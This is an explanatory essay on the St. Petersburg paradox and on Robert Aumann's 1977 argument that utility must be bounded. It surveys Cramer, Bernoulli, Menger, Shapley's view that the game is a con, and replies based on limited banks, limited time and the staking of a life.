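# Robert Aumann's 1977 argument that the St. Petersburg paradox calls for bounded utility

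## The St. Petersburg game and the first argument for a limit on utility

The St. Petersburg paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the results are uncertain. It concerns a coin-tossing game whose average payoff, computed in the usual way, is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay more than a few coins to play it. Nicolas Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, posed the first version in 1713, and mathematicians, economists and philosophers have drawn conflicting lessons from it ever since. In 1977 Robert Aumann, a game theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, drew one of the stronger ones, that there must be a limit to how much a rational agent values any outcome, whether money or anything else. Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician, had argued for the same conclusion in 1934, and his argument grew out of two eighteenth-century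 attempts to explain why the game is worth so little.

### The game

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ units: 2 units for heads on the first toss, 4 if heads first comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. To find the expected value of a gamble, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so every possible outcome contributes exactly one unit:

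½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows past every finite number, so someone who chose among gambles by expected value alone would pay any finite price to play once.

Yet most plays pay very little. Half pay 2 units and another quarter pay 4, so the player has a 3/4 chance of winning at most 4 units, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out. The chance of winning more than 1,000 units is 1 in 512. If the bank ended the game and paid nothing after 40 tosses without heads, the expected value would be just 40 units, even with a top prize of about 1.1 trillion. None of this is strictly a contradiction, but people who chose by expected value would have to sell their houses for a ticket that will probably pay 2 or 4 units.

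### Two early answers

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, proposed a solution in a 1728 letter, included in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (translated 2013). Cramer wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. Economists now call the second kind of value utility and define it through choice. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted sum of those numbers.

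Cramer first supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ coins. His prizes were half the size of those above (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so each of the first 24 outcomes adds half a coin, making 12, and all the later outcomes together add 1. The game is then worth 13 coins. This utility function is already bounded, because the utility of every outcome lies between two finite numbers.

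But Cramer admitted that the ceiling was not quite right, since 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million. In a postscript he tried the square root of the sum instead. With prizes of 2ⁿ units, the expected utility is

½√2 + ¼√4 + ⅛√8 + …

Each term is the previous one divided by √2, so the series is geometric and sums to 1/(√2 − 1), or about 2.41. The sure amount with the same utility is 2.41 squared, about 5.8 units. With Cramer's smaller prizes, it is half that, 2.9 coins.

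Ten years later, Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954), took utility to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth. He reasoned that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already owns. For a player who owns nothing else, toss n contributes (1/2ⁿ) × ln 2ⁿ = (n/2ⁿ) × ln 2. The series ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … adds up to 2, so the expected utility is 2 ln 2, or ln 4, which makes the game worth a sure 4 units. Bernoulli also used the half-size prizes, and found the game worth two ducats to a player who owned nothing, and roughly three to one who owned ten ducats, four to one with a hundred and six to one with a thousand.

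Nicolas replied to Cramer that people refuse to stake 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose, not because an infinite sum is scarcely more useful than 10 or 20 million. He wanted to count very small probabilities as zero. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but he could never decide how small a probability must be to count as zero.

### Menger's larger prizes

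The square root and the logarithm both grow slowly enough to keep expected utility finite when the prizes double. Menger pointed out that the prizes can be made to grow faster than that. In a note to Menger (1979), *The role of uncertainty in economics*, he wrote that he had essentially finished the essay by 1923, eleven years before it was published.

If a utility function has no upper bound, then for every n some outcome has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. A game can offer that outcome as the prize when heads first comes up on toss n. Each n then contributes at least (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the total is again infinite. The proof assumes only that the function is unbounded, so a flatter unbounded curve gives the same result.

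Prizes of 4ⁿ are enough to make the game's expected utility infinite if utility is the square root of money, but the prizes must grow much faster if utility is logarithmic. For the prize at toss n to have a utility of 2ⁿ, it must then be e^(2ⁿ), where e is about 2.718.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize | Prize e^(2ⁿ) | Utility (logarithm) of that prize | Probability × utility |
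|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 54.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

Menger adjusted the prizes to the player's existing wealth, W. He offered W × e^(2ⁿ) − W, which multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2ⁿ) and so raises its logarithm by 2ⁿ (Peters 2011, *Menger 1934 revisited*). Philosophers today usually state the prizes directly as 2ⁿ units of utility rather than in money, whatever it takes to supply them, and every prize is still finite.

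In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that a player with unbounded utility would give any finite amount of money to play such a game, which he rejected as contrary to intuition. By 1970 he was writing that a rational agent's utility should be "taken to be a bounded function", because only then does the paradox go away. Paul Samuelson and Harry Markowitz also accepted Menger's reasoning. A bound is attractive because this single assumption resolves every game of this kind. If no outcome has a utility above some number M, no weighted average of utilities can exceed M either.

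Infinite expected utility also has an odd consequence that doesn't depend on the price of a ticket. The philosopher James Joyce observed that a gamble with infinite expected utility is strictly better than each of its prizes, since all of them are finite. A player who holds a ticket therefore knows in advance that any prize it wins will be worth less than the ticket was.

Still, Arrow's inference depends on keeping expected utility while refusing the gamble. Nicolas Bernoulli would also have refused, but he would have changed the treatment of small probabilities. Someone else might accept the result and play.

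### What the axioms imply

A stronger claim is that the axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded, regardless of anyone's intuitions about coin games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this claim about the axioms of Frank Ramsey, of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and of Leonard Savage. The claim is too strong for at least von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

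Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, starts from an agent's ranking of gambles. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. It must also satisfy two axioms. The first is independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others does not reverse their order. The second is continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent who meets these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility. In the theorem's standard form, though, each gamble has only finitely many outcomes, so unbounded utility is consistent with the axioms. For example, an agent who ranks gambles by expected money has unbounded utility but satisfies every axiom. Any gamble with finitely many prizes has a finite expected value, so comparing two gambles means comparing two ordinary numbers.

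The encyclopedia's argument relies on continuity, which requires some mixture of one dollar and a prize of infinite utility to be exactly as good as two dollars. No mixture is, because any positive chance of the prize, with one dollar otherwise, is better than two dollars for sure, and a zero chance is just one dollar, which is worse. The reasoning is correct, but it excludes only single outcomes with infinite utility. Utility can also be unbounded when every outcome has a finite utility, as long as those utilities have no upper limit. The agent who ranks gambles by expected money never meets an infinitely good prize, so the argument does not apply to that agent.

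Deriving a bound on utility requires ranking gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and the axioms for finite gambles do not determine how to do this. The online essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* constructs an agent who obeys those axioms but gives an infinite gamble a value unconnected to the utilities of its prizes. A further principle must therefore connect a gamble's value to the utilities of its prizes. It is enough to assume that improving some of a gamble's prizes never makes the gamble worse, which is a weak assumption.

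Now let G be a gamble with prizes of utility 2ⁿ, and let Gₖ be the same gamble except that it pays nothing, with utility 0, if the first k tosses are all tails. Gₖ has expected utility k, and G is at least as good as Gₖ for every k. Suppose someone can have either a sure outcome of utility 1 or a probability p of playing G and nothing otherwise. For any positive p, however small, we can choose k larger than 1/p, so that the same chance of playing Gₖ has expected utility pk, which is more than 1. By independence, the chance of playing G is at least as good as that. Every positive chance of G is therefore better than the sure outcome, while a zero chance is worse, so continuity fails just as it did with the infinite prize. Anyone who keeps all these principles and admits G into the ranking has to deny that prizes of utility 2ⁿ exist for every n.

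Savage's 1954 system admits G automatically. His agents choose among acts, and any assignment of an outcome to each possible state of the world counts as an act. If utility is unbounded, some act is a St. Petersburg game, which leads to a contradiction with the axioms. The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* notes that Savage was at first unaware of this, and Peter Fishburn later supplied the proof.

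The result is also not hard to avoid. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced the restriction with a condition on cutting off an act's extreme outcomes. The resulting theory allows unbounded utility and covers familiar cases such as normal distributions. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's system, nobody can construct gambles at will, and utility may be unbounded even though every prospect the agent actually faces has a finite value. Savage's axioms therefore imply a bound only because they require the agent to rank every infinite gamble, and a defender of unbounded utility will question that requirement. *Utility need not be bounded* argues that anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they imply a bound needs a separate reason to want one.

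### The price of the ticket

The physicist Ole Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, objected that Menger's calculation counted the utility a player gains from a free ticket but left out the utility lost in paying for one. This omission matters for logarithmic utility, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Half the time the coin lands heads on the first toss, and the player finishes with the original wealth, minus the price, plus the smallest prize. If the price is high enough to reduce this total to zero, the loss of utility is infinite too. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, conclude that a player with logarithmic utility never pays more than total wealth plus the smallest prize, however fast the other prizes grow.

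They are right that Arrow's sentence about paying any finite amount is false for the logarithm. (The history is shakier. Peters holds that Daniel Bernoulli never subtracted the price properly either, but an equation in section 19 of Bernoulli's paper subtracts it from every outcome.) Even with the correction, the advice is not sensible. Offered the prizes in the table, a player with 100 units and logarithmic utility would pay 107.38 for a ticket, borrowing the difference, although half the time this would leave the player with a hundredth of a unit. The limit on the price also depends on logarithmic utility falling without bound as wealth approaches zero. Square-root utility does not do this, and a player who had it would give up everything for a ticket to the game with prizes of 4ⁿ.

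Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, found a simpler way around the objection, which is to ask what sure gift the player would turn down in order to play for free. The player pays nothing, so there is no infinite loss, and with Menger's prizes no finite gift is large enough to make the player give up the game. In a blog post, *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*, Varma noted that a person with logarithmic utility would not pay a trillion dollars to play but would still choose the game over a sure trillion. Menger's construction therefore still works when the question is about a gift, which is arguably the question he had in mind.

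Peters and Gell-Mann also reply that amounts of money are finite, so the usefulness of money stays finite even if the utility function has no bound. This may well be true of money, but it is less obviously true of everything a person could want. The question of what prizes anyone could really offer was central to the 1977 exchange.

That exchange consists of three consecutive papers in the April 1977 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Lloyd Shapley opened it with "The St. Petersburg Paradox: A Con Game?". Aumann (1977) replied in *The St. Petersburg paradox*, on pages 443 to 445, and Shapley answered in "Lotteries and Menus: A Comment on Unbounded Utilities".

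## Shapley's view that the game is a con

Shapley had made the argument five years before the journal exchange, in *The Petersburg Paradox* (1972), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He agreed that rational people would not pay a large fee to play the game, because, he argued, they would not believe the promise to pay the prizes. If so, refusing to pay a large fee is not evidence against risk neutrality, which means valuing money in proportion to its amount and so ranking gambles by expected money alone.

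### The hidden premise

The usual argument against risk neutrality is that a risk-neutral player would give up everything for a ticket, which is absurd. Shapley pointed out that this argument also assumes that the player expects to collect the prize however late the first heads comes. A first heads on toss 60 would entitle the player to more than a billion billion units. The absurd conclusion shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one, and Shapley thought it absurd in itself to assume that the player expects to be paid such sums.

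This objection addresses the puzzle itself, because the expected value is infinite only if the game includes prizes that nobody could pay. Without them, the game has a modest finite value. A player can therefore trust the bank to pay even very large sums and still have a good reason to refuse a high price. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point more bluntly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that anyone offering the game "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank".

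Selling tickets without the money to honour them would also be a profitable fraud. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, describes a simulation by the psychologist Lola Lopes of 100 businesses that each tried to sell a million games and closed if they fell $10,000 into debt. Only 19 survived when the fee was $25, but 90 survived when it was $100, with an average gain of $55.9 million. A risk-neutral player who believed the promise would think $100 a bargain, while the seller would usually get rich without ever having the funds the rules require.

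*A St.Petersburg Market* (Kaneko, 2022) reports Shapley's view that the paradox is empirical, not mathematical. Ranking gambles by expected money involves no contradiction and conflicts only with what sensible people would do if someone offered them the game. But if the evidence is how people respond to offers, it matters whether the offer is credible. We can't judge risk neutrality by people's reactions to real sellers and then calculate the expected value for a seller who could not exist.

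A critic can still ask whether a risk-neutral player should give up everything for a ticket if the bank really would pay. Most people would still say no. A defender of Shapley could answer that our intuitions come from dealing with sellers who have limited funds, and that we may be unable to set this experience aside when told to. That is a reasonable doubt about the intuition, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

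### What a limited bank can offer

Suppose the prizes are in cents and the banker has 2¹⁰⁰ cents. If the game pays nothing after 100 tails, it is worth 100 cents, one for each toss. If the banker instead pays out everything he has after 100 tails, the player has a further 1/2¹⁰⁰ chance of winning 2¹⁰⁰ cents, which raises the game's worth to 101 cents.

For a bank with any amount B, let m be the last toss whose prize it can pay in full, so that 2ᵐ is no more than B but 2ᵐ⁺¹ is. The first m tosses contribute m units. The chance that they all land tails is 1/2ᵐ, and the bank then pays B. The game is worth

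m + B/2ᵐ

units, where the last term is at least 1 and less than 2. Doubling the bank's funds adds exactly one unit to the value of the game.

| Bank's funds | Last prize it can pay in full | Value if it pays nothing after that | Value if it then pays all it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| $47,000 | toss 22 | 22 cents | 23.1 cents |
| $4.2 trillion | toss 48 | 48 cents | 49.5 cents |
| 2¹⁰⁰ cents | toss 100 | 100 cents | 101 cents |

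The middle row is Kaneko's comparison. The US federal budget for 2018 was about $4.2 trillion, or roughly 2⁴⁹ cents, so a banker with all of it could offer a game worth only about 50 cents. A banker with 2¹⁰⁰ cents would have about three million billion times as much, but the game would still be worth only a dollar. If the prizes were in dollars instead of cents, the federal budget could back a game worth about $43. It is not absurd for a risk-neutral person to pay 50 cents for the federal-budget game with prizes in cents, or $43 for the one with prizes in dollars.

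The calculation is older than Shapley's paper. Neugebauer reports that in 1837 Siméon Denis Poisson, using the half-size prizes, valued the game at N/2 coins for a bank with 2ᴺ coins. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand tried to get around the bank's limit by paying in grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, which are less scarce than coins. This hardly helps, because a unit a million times smaller lets the same bank cover only about 20 more tosses.

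But disbelief can't be the only reason people pay so little. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with games capped at between one and nine tosses. The top prize in the longest game was €512, and each game cost 25 cents less than its expected value. Four in five participants accepted the three-toss game, but more refused as the games got longer. In Neugebauer's experiments, bids stopped rising once the top prize passed €16. An experimenter can afford to pay such sums, so most of these people were probably not risk-neutral. This doesn't refute Shapley's claim, because a way of valuing money can be uncommon without being absurd.

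### A market with no trade

In *Toward a Resolution of the St.Petersburg Paradox*, Kaneko accepts that a finite budget removes the original paradox but argues that it creates another. Suppose the banker charges a fee for a game that ends after m tosses and is worth m cents. If the fee is more than m cents, risk-neutral players won't buy. If it is m cents or less, the banker expects no profit and also has to pay for running the game. No fee lets both sides gain, so the market disappears. Kaneko calls this "Shapley's vacuousness" and therefore considers the finite budget a resolution only "in the narrow sense".

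Real people buy gambles at prices well above their expected value, as state lotteries show. Kaneko considers a banker with $47,000, about the average yearly income in 35 developed countries, who can pay a top prize of $41,943. The game's expected value is then 22 cents, so no risk-neutral person would play even at a fee of 50 cents. In Kaneko's alternative model, people can't take in probabilities below some threshold, around 1 in 33,000 for many of them, but they remember the advertised top prize. About 443 of 1,000 such people buy a ticket at $10. That number depends on the thresholds Kaneko assumes and on a rule for how people choose between options they can't compare, so the model shows how such a market could exist but doesn't establish how large a real one would be.

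This objection to Shapley is weaker than it may appear. When two risk-neutral people with the same beliefs bet for money, one expects to lose whatever the other expects to gain, so they never both expect to gain. This is true of a single coin toss as well as the St. Petersburg game. The existence of lotteries shows that not everyone ranks gambles by expected money, but Shapley did not need to deny that. It does count against Shapley's further conclusion, as Kaneko reports it, that the paradox has little relevance to economics, because lotteries, like insurance, involve large sums at small probabilities.

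### Small doubts and large prizes

A more serious difficulty is that doubting the bank may not be enough to make the game's expected value finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, who observed in 2012 that the expected value stays infinite if the player gives the bank's promise any positive probability. If there is one chance in a billion that the bank will pay every prize, and otherwise it pays nothing, each toss still adds a billionth of a unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. This objection applies when the prizes are money, because the risk-neutral person whom Shapley defends values every additional unit of money equally. It does not apply to someone whose utility for money is bounded.

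Shapley's defender can answer that the player shouldn't doubt all the prizes equally. A bank is more likely to be able to pay 2¹⁰ units than 2⁴⁰. Let cₙ be the probability that the bank would pay if heads first came on toss n. The game's expected value is then

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

If these probabilities are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the game is worth 2 units, even though the player gives every prize some chance of being genuine. The value is finite only if doubt grows quickly enough. If the probabilities are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the value is infinite again.

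Gradually increasing doubt about larger prizes cannot make the sum finite if the player gives any positive probability to the hypothesis that the bank can pay every prize, because no cₙ can then fall below that probability. The player must give the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. This is demanding because an inexhaustible bank is very hard to believe in but is not a contradiction. However, the infinite total depends on sums of money that mean very little. If the hypothesis has one chance in a billion of being true, it contributes a single unit to the expected value only after a billion tosses, when the prize is a number with about 300 million digits. Shapley's argument now depends on certainty that nobody could ever pay that, which is tempting to accept but goes beyond ordinary caution about a seller.

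The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also replies that the bank does not need unlimited funds in advance, because the coin will almost certainly land heads at some point and the bank can then raise whatever finite sum it owes. This is a poor answer for an ordinary bank, which cannot raise every finite sum. With prizes in cents, a first head on toss 60 would cost the bank more than 2,700 times the 2018 federal budget.

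A central bank could do better by giving the winner a blank cheque and creating the money. Jeffrey replied that so much new money would cause inflation, and the largest prizes would then buy too little to make the expected utility infinite. The encyclopedia answers that the game's designer can allow for inflation and set the prizes so that their utility doubles each time. But this works only if something can supply that much utility, and printing money can't if goods and services are limited. The encyclopedia suggests an imaginary machine that produces any experience the player wants, and Aumann also turned to prizes other than money. Moving to such prizes gives up the original case against risk neutrality about money, which Shapley set out to answer.

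### Brito and the shortage of time

Aumann subtitled his 1977 reply "A Discussion of Some Recent Comments". The comments included Shapley's paper and Brito's *Becker's theory of the allocation of time and the St. Petersburg Paradox* (1975), which appealed to a shortage of time instead of money. Later writers disagree about how Brito's argument worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a limit on the number of tosses, because each toss takes time and the player will eventually die. Neugebauer writes that Brito used the scarcity of time to justify a bounded utility function. In *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), Muller and Marwala also describe it as an argument about utility. Cox and colleagues say only that limited time bounds the value of the game.

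Brito applied the economist Gary Becker's theory of how people use their time, and most likely derived a bound on utility from it. The theory concerns the time people need to enjoy what they buy, not how long a gamble takes. On this theory, satisfaction comes from activities that need both goods and time. A meal, for example, requires food and an hour to eat it. A large enough prize could pay for the best of everything, but the winner would still have only so many hours to enjoy it.

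A limit on tosses would also be a much worse solution. At one toss per second, a player could make about 31.5 million tosses in a year. A game with that limit has a finite expected value, but it is about 31.5 million units, so a risk-neutral player would still pay a fortune to play. The limit is also easy to avoid by replacing all the tosses with a single dart thrown at random at a line. The dart has a one-half chance of landing in the first half, a one-quarter chance of landing in the next quarter, and so on.

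Limited time bounds utility only if there is also a limit to how good an hour can be, and a critic of bounded utility may well reject that limit. If a person has T hours left and no hour can yield more than v units of utility, then no prize can be worth more than T × v. But if spending more money could improve an hour without limit, even very slowly, utility would have no upper bound.

Tyler Cowen and Jack High objected in 1988 that the game could provide the missing time. In the version that Neugebauer describes, each tails gives the player one more minute to live, in addition to the money. This would be enough time for the tossing if each toss took no more than a minute. But it wouldn't restore an infinite expected utility if the value of a minute is limited, because the player gets on average only one tails, and so one extra minute, before the first heads. To do that, the extra time would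 have to double along with the money, with 2ⁿ minutes for heads on toss n. The expected gain in life would then be infinite, and if each added minute were worth at least some fixed amount, the expected utility would be infinite too, even without the money.

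## Aumann's argument from a long and happy life

Aumann thought Shapley had dealt with only part of the problem. In a footnote to his reply, which Kaneko quotes, he remarked that Shapley apparently "thinks that he has actually resolved the whole paradox". Kaneko objects that Shapley did not literally claim this, and Shapley's con-game paper defended only risk neutrality about money. But Menger had already shown how to restate the game in units of utility, and doubts about whether the seller can pay don't obviously apply to that version.

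### Prizes that no bank has to pay

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes page 444 of Aumann's paper, where he says that the prizes need not be commodities. The lottery ticket itself might be "some kind of open-ended activity" that leads to sensations the player has never had. His examples are entering a monastery, climbing a mountain and doing research that might have spectacular results.

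These examples have no seller to distrust. A novice who enters a monastery gives up an ordinary life for an uncertain chance of religious experience, and nobody needs funds to provide that experience. Shapley's reason for disbelief therefore does not apply, at least in its original form.

Still, entering a monastery would be a St. Petersburg game only if the possible experiences had utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, each half as likely as the one before, and Aumann's examples give no reason to expect such a series. A sceptic could add that a human brain can hold only so much joy at once, though that would limit how good each moment can be and not the number of moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in Heaven as a prize of the kind Aumann had in mind, and says there is no clear reason why their marginal utility should fall.

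This is consistent with Aumann's conclusion that utility has a ceiling, but the ceiling has to come from the person's preferences among gambles rather than from a shortage of good things. The millionth day in Heaven could be as pleasant as the first and still add less utility, if the person would risk less to get it.

### Staking a life

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Aumann's main argument. If utility had no upper bound, then for any positive probability, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

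The derivation is short. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let immediate death have utility 0 and a long, happy life utility 1. Choose any probability p between 0 and 1. If utility has no ceiling, some prize c has a utility u(c) greater than 1/p. A gamble that gives c with probability p and immediate death otherwise has the expected utility

p × u(c) + (1 − p) × 0 > p × 1/p = 1,

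so it is better than the long life. At a probability of one in a million, any prize with a utility above a million is enough.

Suppose that someone refuses every such gamble when the chance of winning is one in a million, whatever the prize. Then u(c)/1,000,000 is at most 1 for every c, so no outcome has a utility above a million. More generally, if someone refuses all these gambles at probability p, no outcome has a utility above 1/p for them.

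Suppose the prizes are happy years and the long life is 80 more years. The table gives the number of years a prize must exceed for the gamble to be better than the 80 sure years.

| Utility of t happy years | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t/80 | 80,000 years | 80 million years |
| √(t/80) | 80 million years | 80 trillion years |
| ln(1 + t)/ln 81 | a number with 1,909 digits | a number with about 1.9 million digits |
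| 10,000t/(t + 799,920) | 88,880 years | no prize is enough |

Only the function in the last row has an upper limit, 10,000. The square root and the logarithm require much bigger prizes, but some prize is still large enough. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, makes the same point about ethical theories on which the value of happy life grows with its length or with the number of people. The point holds however slowly the value grows, as long as it has no upper limit.

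Because each of these gambles has just two outcomes, Aumann's argument doesn't need an endless series of prizes or the extra principles for ranking infinite gambles that Menger's game requires. A person can accept every gamble in the table and still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but Aumann objects that such a person is unreasonable.

A critic might say that the premise is too close to the conclusion. For someone who ranks gambles by expected utility, having a ceiling is equivalent to refusing all of these gambles at some probability. A ceiling of M leads to refusal at 1/M, and refusal at p implies a ceiling of at most 1/p. Goodsell even introduces unbounded utility as the hypothesis that any probability of a sufficiently important outcome is worth sacrificing one's life for, and then defends it. The argument is still useful, because most people have a view about throwing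 their lives away, while few have one about whether a function is bounded. But it can't persuade someone who has considered the gamble and is willing to take it.

As with Arrow's inference, refusing the gamble implies a ceiling on utility only for someone who accepts expected utility theory and, unlike Nicolas Bernoulli, doesn't count very small probabilities as zero.

Disbelief can be a problem here too. In the derivation, p is the person's own probability of actually getting the prize, so p already reflects any doubts about the offer. But a careful person may find 80 trillion happy years much less credible than 80 million, and so never meet an offer in which the prize grows while its probability stays the same. That person could turn down every actual offer and still have unbounded utility. Aumann therefore has to rely on how we judge an imaginary offer, and we may be no better at suspending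 disbelief about endless life than about Shapley's bank.

The argument limits utility only from above. For a floor, we need to turn it around. Suppose a gamble gives the long, happy life with probability 1 − p and some terrible outcome b otherwise. If utility has no floor, then for every p some b has a utility below −(1 − p)/p, and the gamble's expected utility,

(1 − p) + p × u(b),

is less than 0. The person should then choose immediate death over a long life with a one-in-a-million risk of b. Anyone who would accept that risk whatever b might be has a floor no lower than −999,999. I suspect many would hesitate, though, if b were a million years of torture, so this version is less persuasive than Aumann's. Bounded utility in the full sense needs both.

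### A life of infinite value

Lehmann, a computer scientist at Aumann's university, calls the argument very convincing against unbounded utility but thinks it does not work against infinite utility. An infinitely good outcome, at any positive probability, would outweigh any finite one. Lehmann suggests that the long, happy life may be infinitely good, and perhaps the best outcome there is. In that case, no one would give it up for any prize c.

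The proposal conflicts with continuity. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The operation leads to a long, happy life with probability λ and to death on the operating table otherwise. Continuity implies that the patient is indifferent between having the operation and doing nothing at some λ between 0 and 1. Lehmann sees nothing irrational in a patient who prefers the operation at every positive λ, and compares the case to Pascal's wager, where the prize is eternal bliss.

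Lehmann's theory gives up independence as well. It uses infinite and infinitely small numbers, and it treats one utility as greater than another only if the difference is more than an infinitely small fraction of the larger one. If death has utility 1, a few more weeks utility 2 and the long life an infinite utility H, the weeks are better than death. But mixing each of them half and half with the long life gives utilities of (H + 2)/2 and (H + 1)/2. The difference of ½ is an infinitely small fraction of either, so the patient is indifferent between the mixtures, which independence forbids. Lehmann defends this with the example of a lottery for a week in Hawaii, where a buyer who is thinking only about Hawaii may not care whether the losers get a free magazine. Answering Aumann doesn't require giving up independence, however. If we compared the same infinite numbers in the ordinary way, only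 continuity would fail.

Eighty years is about 29,000 days. If each extra day made life only finitely many times better, all 29,000 together would too. So if a few weeks of life have finite value and 80 years have infinite value, one extra day somewhere in between must change the value from finite to infinite. At that point the patient should give up a guaranteed life for a one-in-a-billion chance of living one day longer, with immediate death otherwise. This is surely as hard to accept as Aumann's gamble.

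In any case, the reply doesn't make unbounded utility defensible. If a long life is the best outcome, its utility is the upper bound. If other outcomes can be any finite number of times better than a long life, we can take the long life as our unit again and repeat Aumann's argument.

### Shapley's menus

In *Lotteries and Menus*, Shapley (1976) answered that whether utility is bounded is independent of the St. Petersburg paradox. Aumann's argument supports this in one respect, since it does not use the coin game. But Shapley's two reasons also make it less clear what bounding utility would achieve.

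One reason is that bounding utility need not make risk neutrality about money look any less absurd in the coin game. Suppose the game stops after a million tails and then pays 2 to the power of a million units. Let the player's utility equal the amount of money up to that sum and stay flat above it. Both the payoffs and the utilities are now bounded, but a ticket is still worth 1,000,001 units. If the price can be absurd even when utility is bounded, its absurdity can't prove that utility must be bounded. This is a good objection to Arrow, who inferred the bound from the paradox, but Aumann's long-life argument has a different starting point.

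Shapley's other reason is that unbounded utility causes trouble even without a lottery, when someone simply picks an outcome from a menu. He illustrates this with a game he calls "Blank Check". The name suggests a puzzle like one on the website AskPhilosophers, in which an aunt with infinite money sends you a signed cheque for your birthday and lets you fill in any finite amount. Each extra dollar gives you at least a little more utility, so whatever you write, you should have written more, though even a cheque for $1 is better than one you never cash.

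A ceiling on utility only partly helps with this. Suppose x dollars have a utility of 1 − 1/x, for amounts of at least a dollar. Utility keeps rising and never reaches 1, so there is still no best amount. But someone who stops at $1,000 misses out on less than a thousandth of a unit, and someone who stops at $1 million misses out on less than a millionth. So we can stop once the possible loss is too small to matter. With logarithmic utility we can't, because multiplying any amount by about 22,000 adds another 10 units. There is a best choice only if utility stops rising altogether, as Cramer supposed it did at 2²⁴ coins.

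Even this partial help depends on gambles, because calling a loss small requires comparing differences in utility, and in this theory those comparisons come from choices between gambles. Choosing from Shapley's menus requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and the utility functions x and 1 − 1/x rank all amounts in the same order, although only the second is bounded. The cheque has no best amount because the menu has no largest one, so the puzzle gives us little reason to prefer bounded utility to unbounded.

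### How high is the ceiling?

Any ceiling on utility, however high, was enough for Arrow's purposes. But a ceiling is much less helpful to someone who objects to staking a life on a long shot, because a ceiling of M rules out such gambles only at probabilities of 1/M or less. Under the bounded function in the table, a person should refuse the gamble at one in a million but should still give up 80 sure years for a one-in-1,000 chance of 90,000.

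If utility has a ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰ and some prizes come close to it, a person should still stake a long life on a chance of one in 10⁹⁹. A chance of one in a million is roughly that of 20 heads in a row, and one in 10¹⁰⁰ is roughly that of 332. A theory that tells people to refuse the gamble only from 332 heads onward doesn't help someone who is already appalled by it at 20.

The cases in which refusal seems most obviously right support only very high ceilings on utility. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks our intuitions clearly favour keeping a certain 100 years of good life over a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning. They probably do, but refusing at that probability only shows that no outcome is worth more than 10¹⁰⁰ such lives. A person with a ceiling of 1,000 such lives must refuse to give up their own for a one-in-1,000 chance of any prize, including prizes for other people.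 Anyone who would die for a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a city values that outcome at least 1,000 times as much as their own life. So a lower ceiling is more likely to forbid a sacrifice that we admire.

Goodsell also repeats an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that applies to any ceiling on utility, however high. In a version about length of life, a person chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives an ordinary life plus an extra chocolate bar on heads, and N happy years on tails. The second gives the same ordinary life without the chocolate bar on heads, and 100N happy years on tails. If N years are already close enough to the ceiling, multiplying them by 100 adds less utility than the chocolate bar does, so the person should choose the first gamble. Goodsell, whose own version uses lives saved instead of years, finds this ridiculous.

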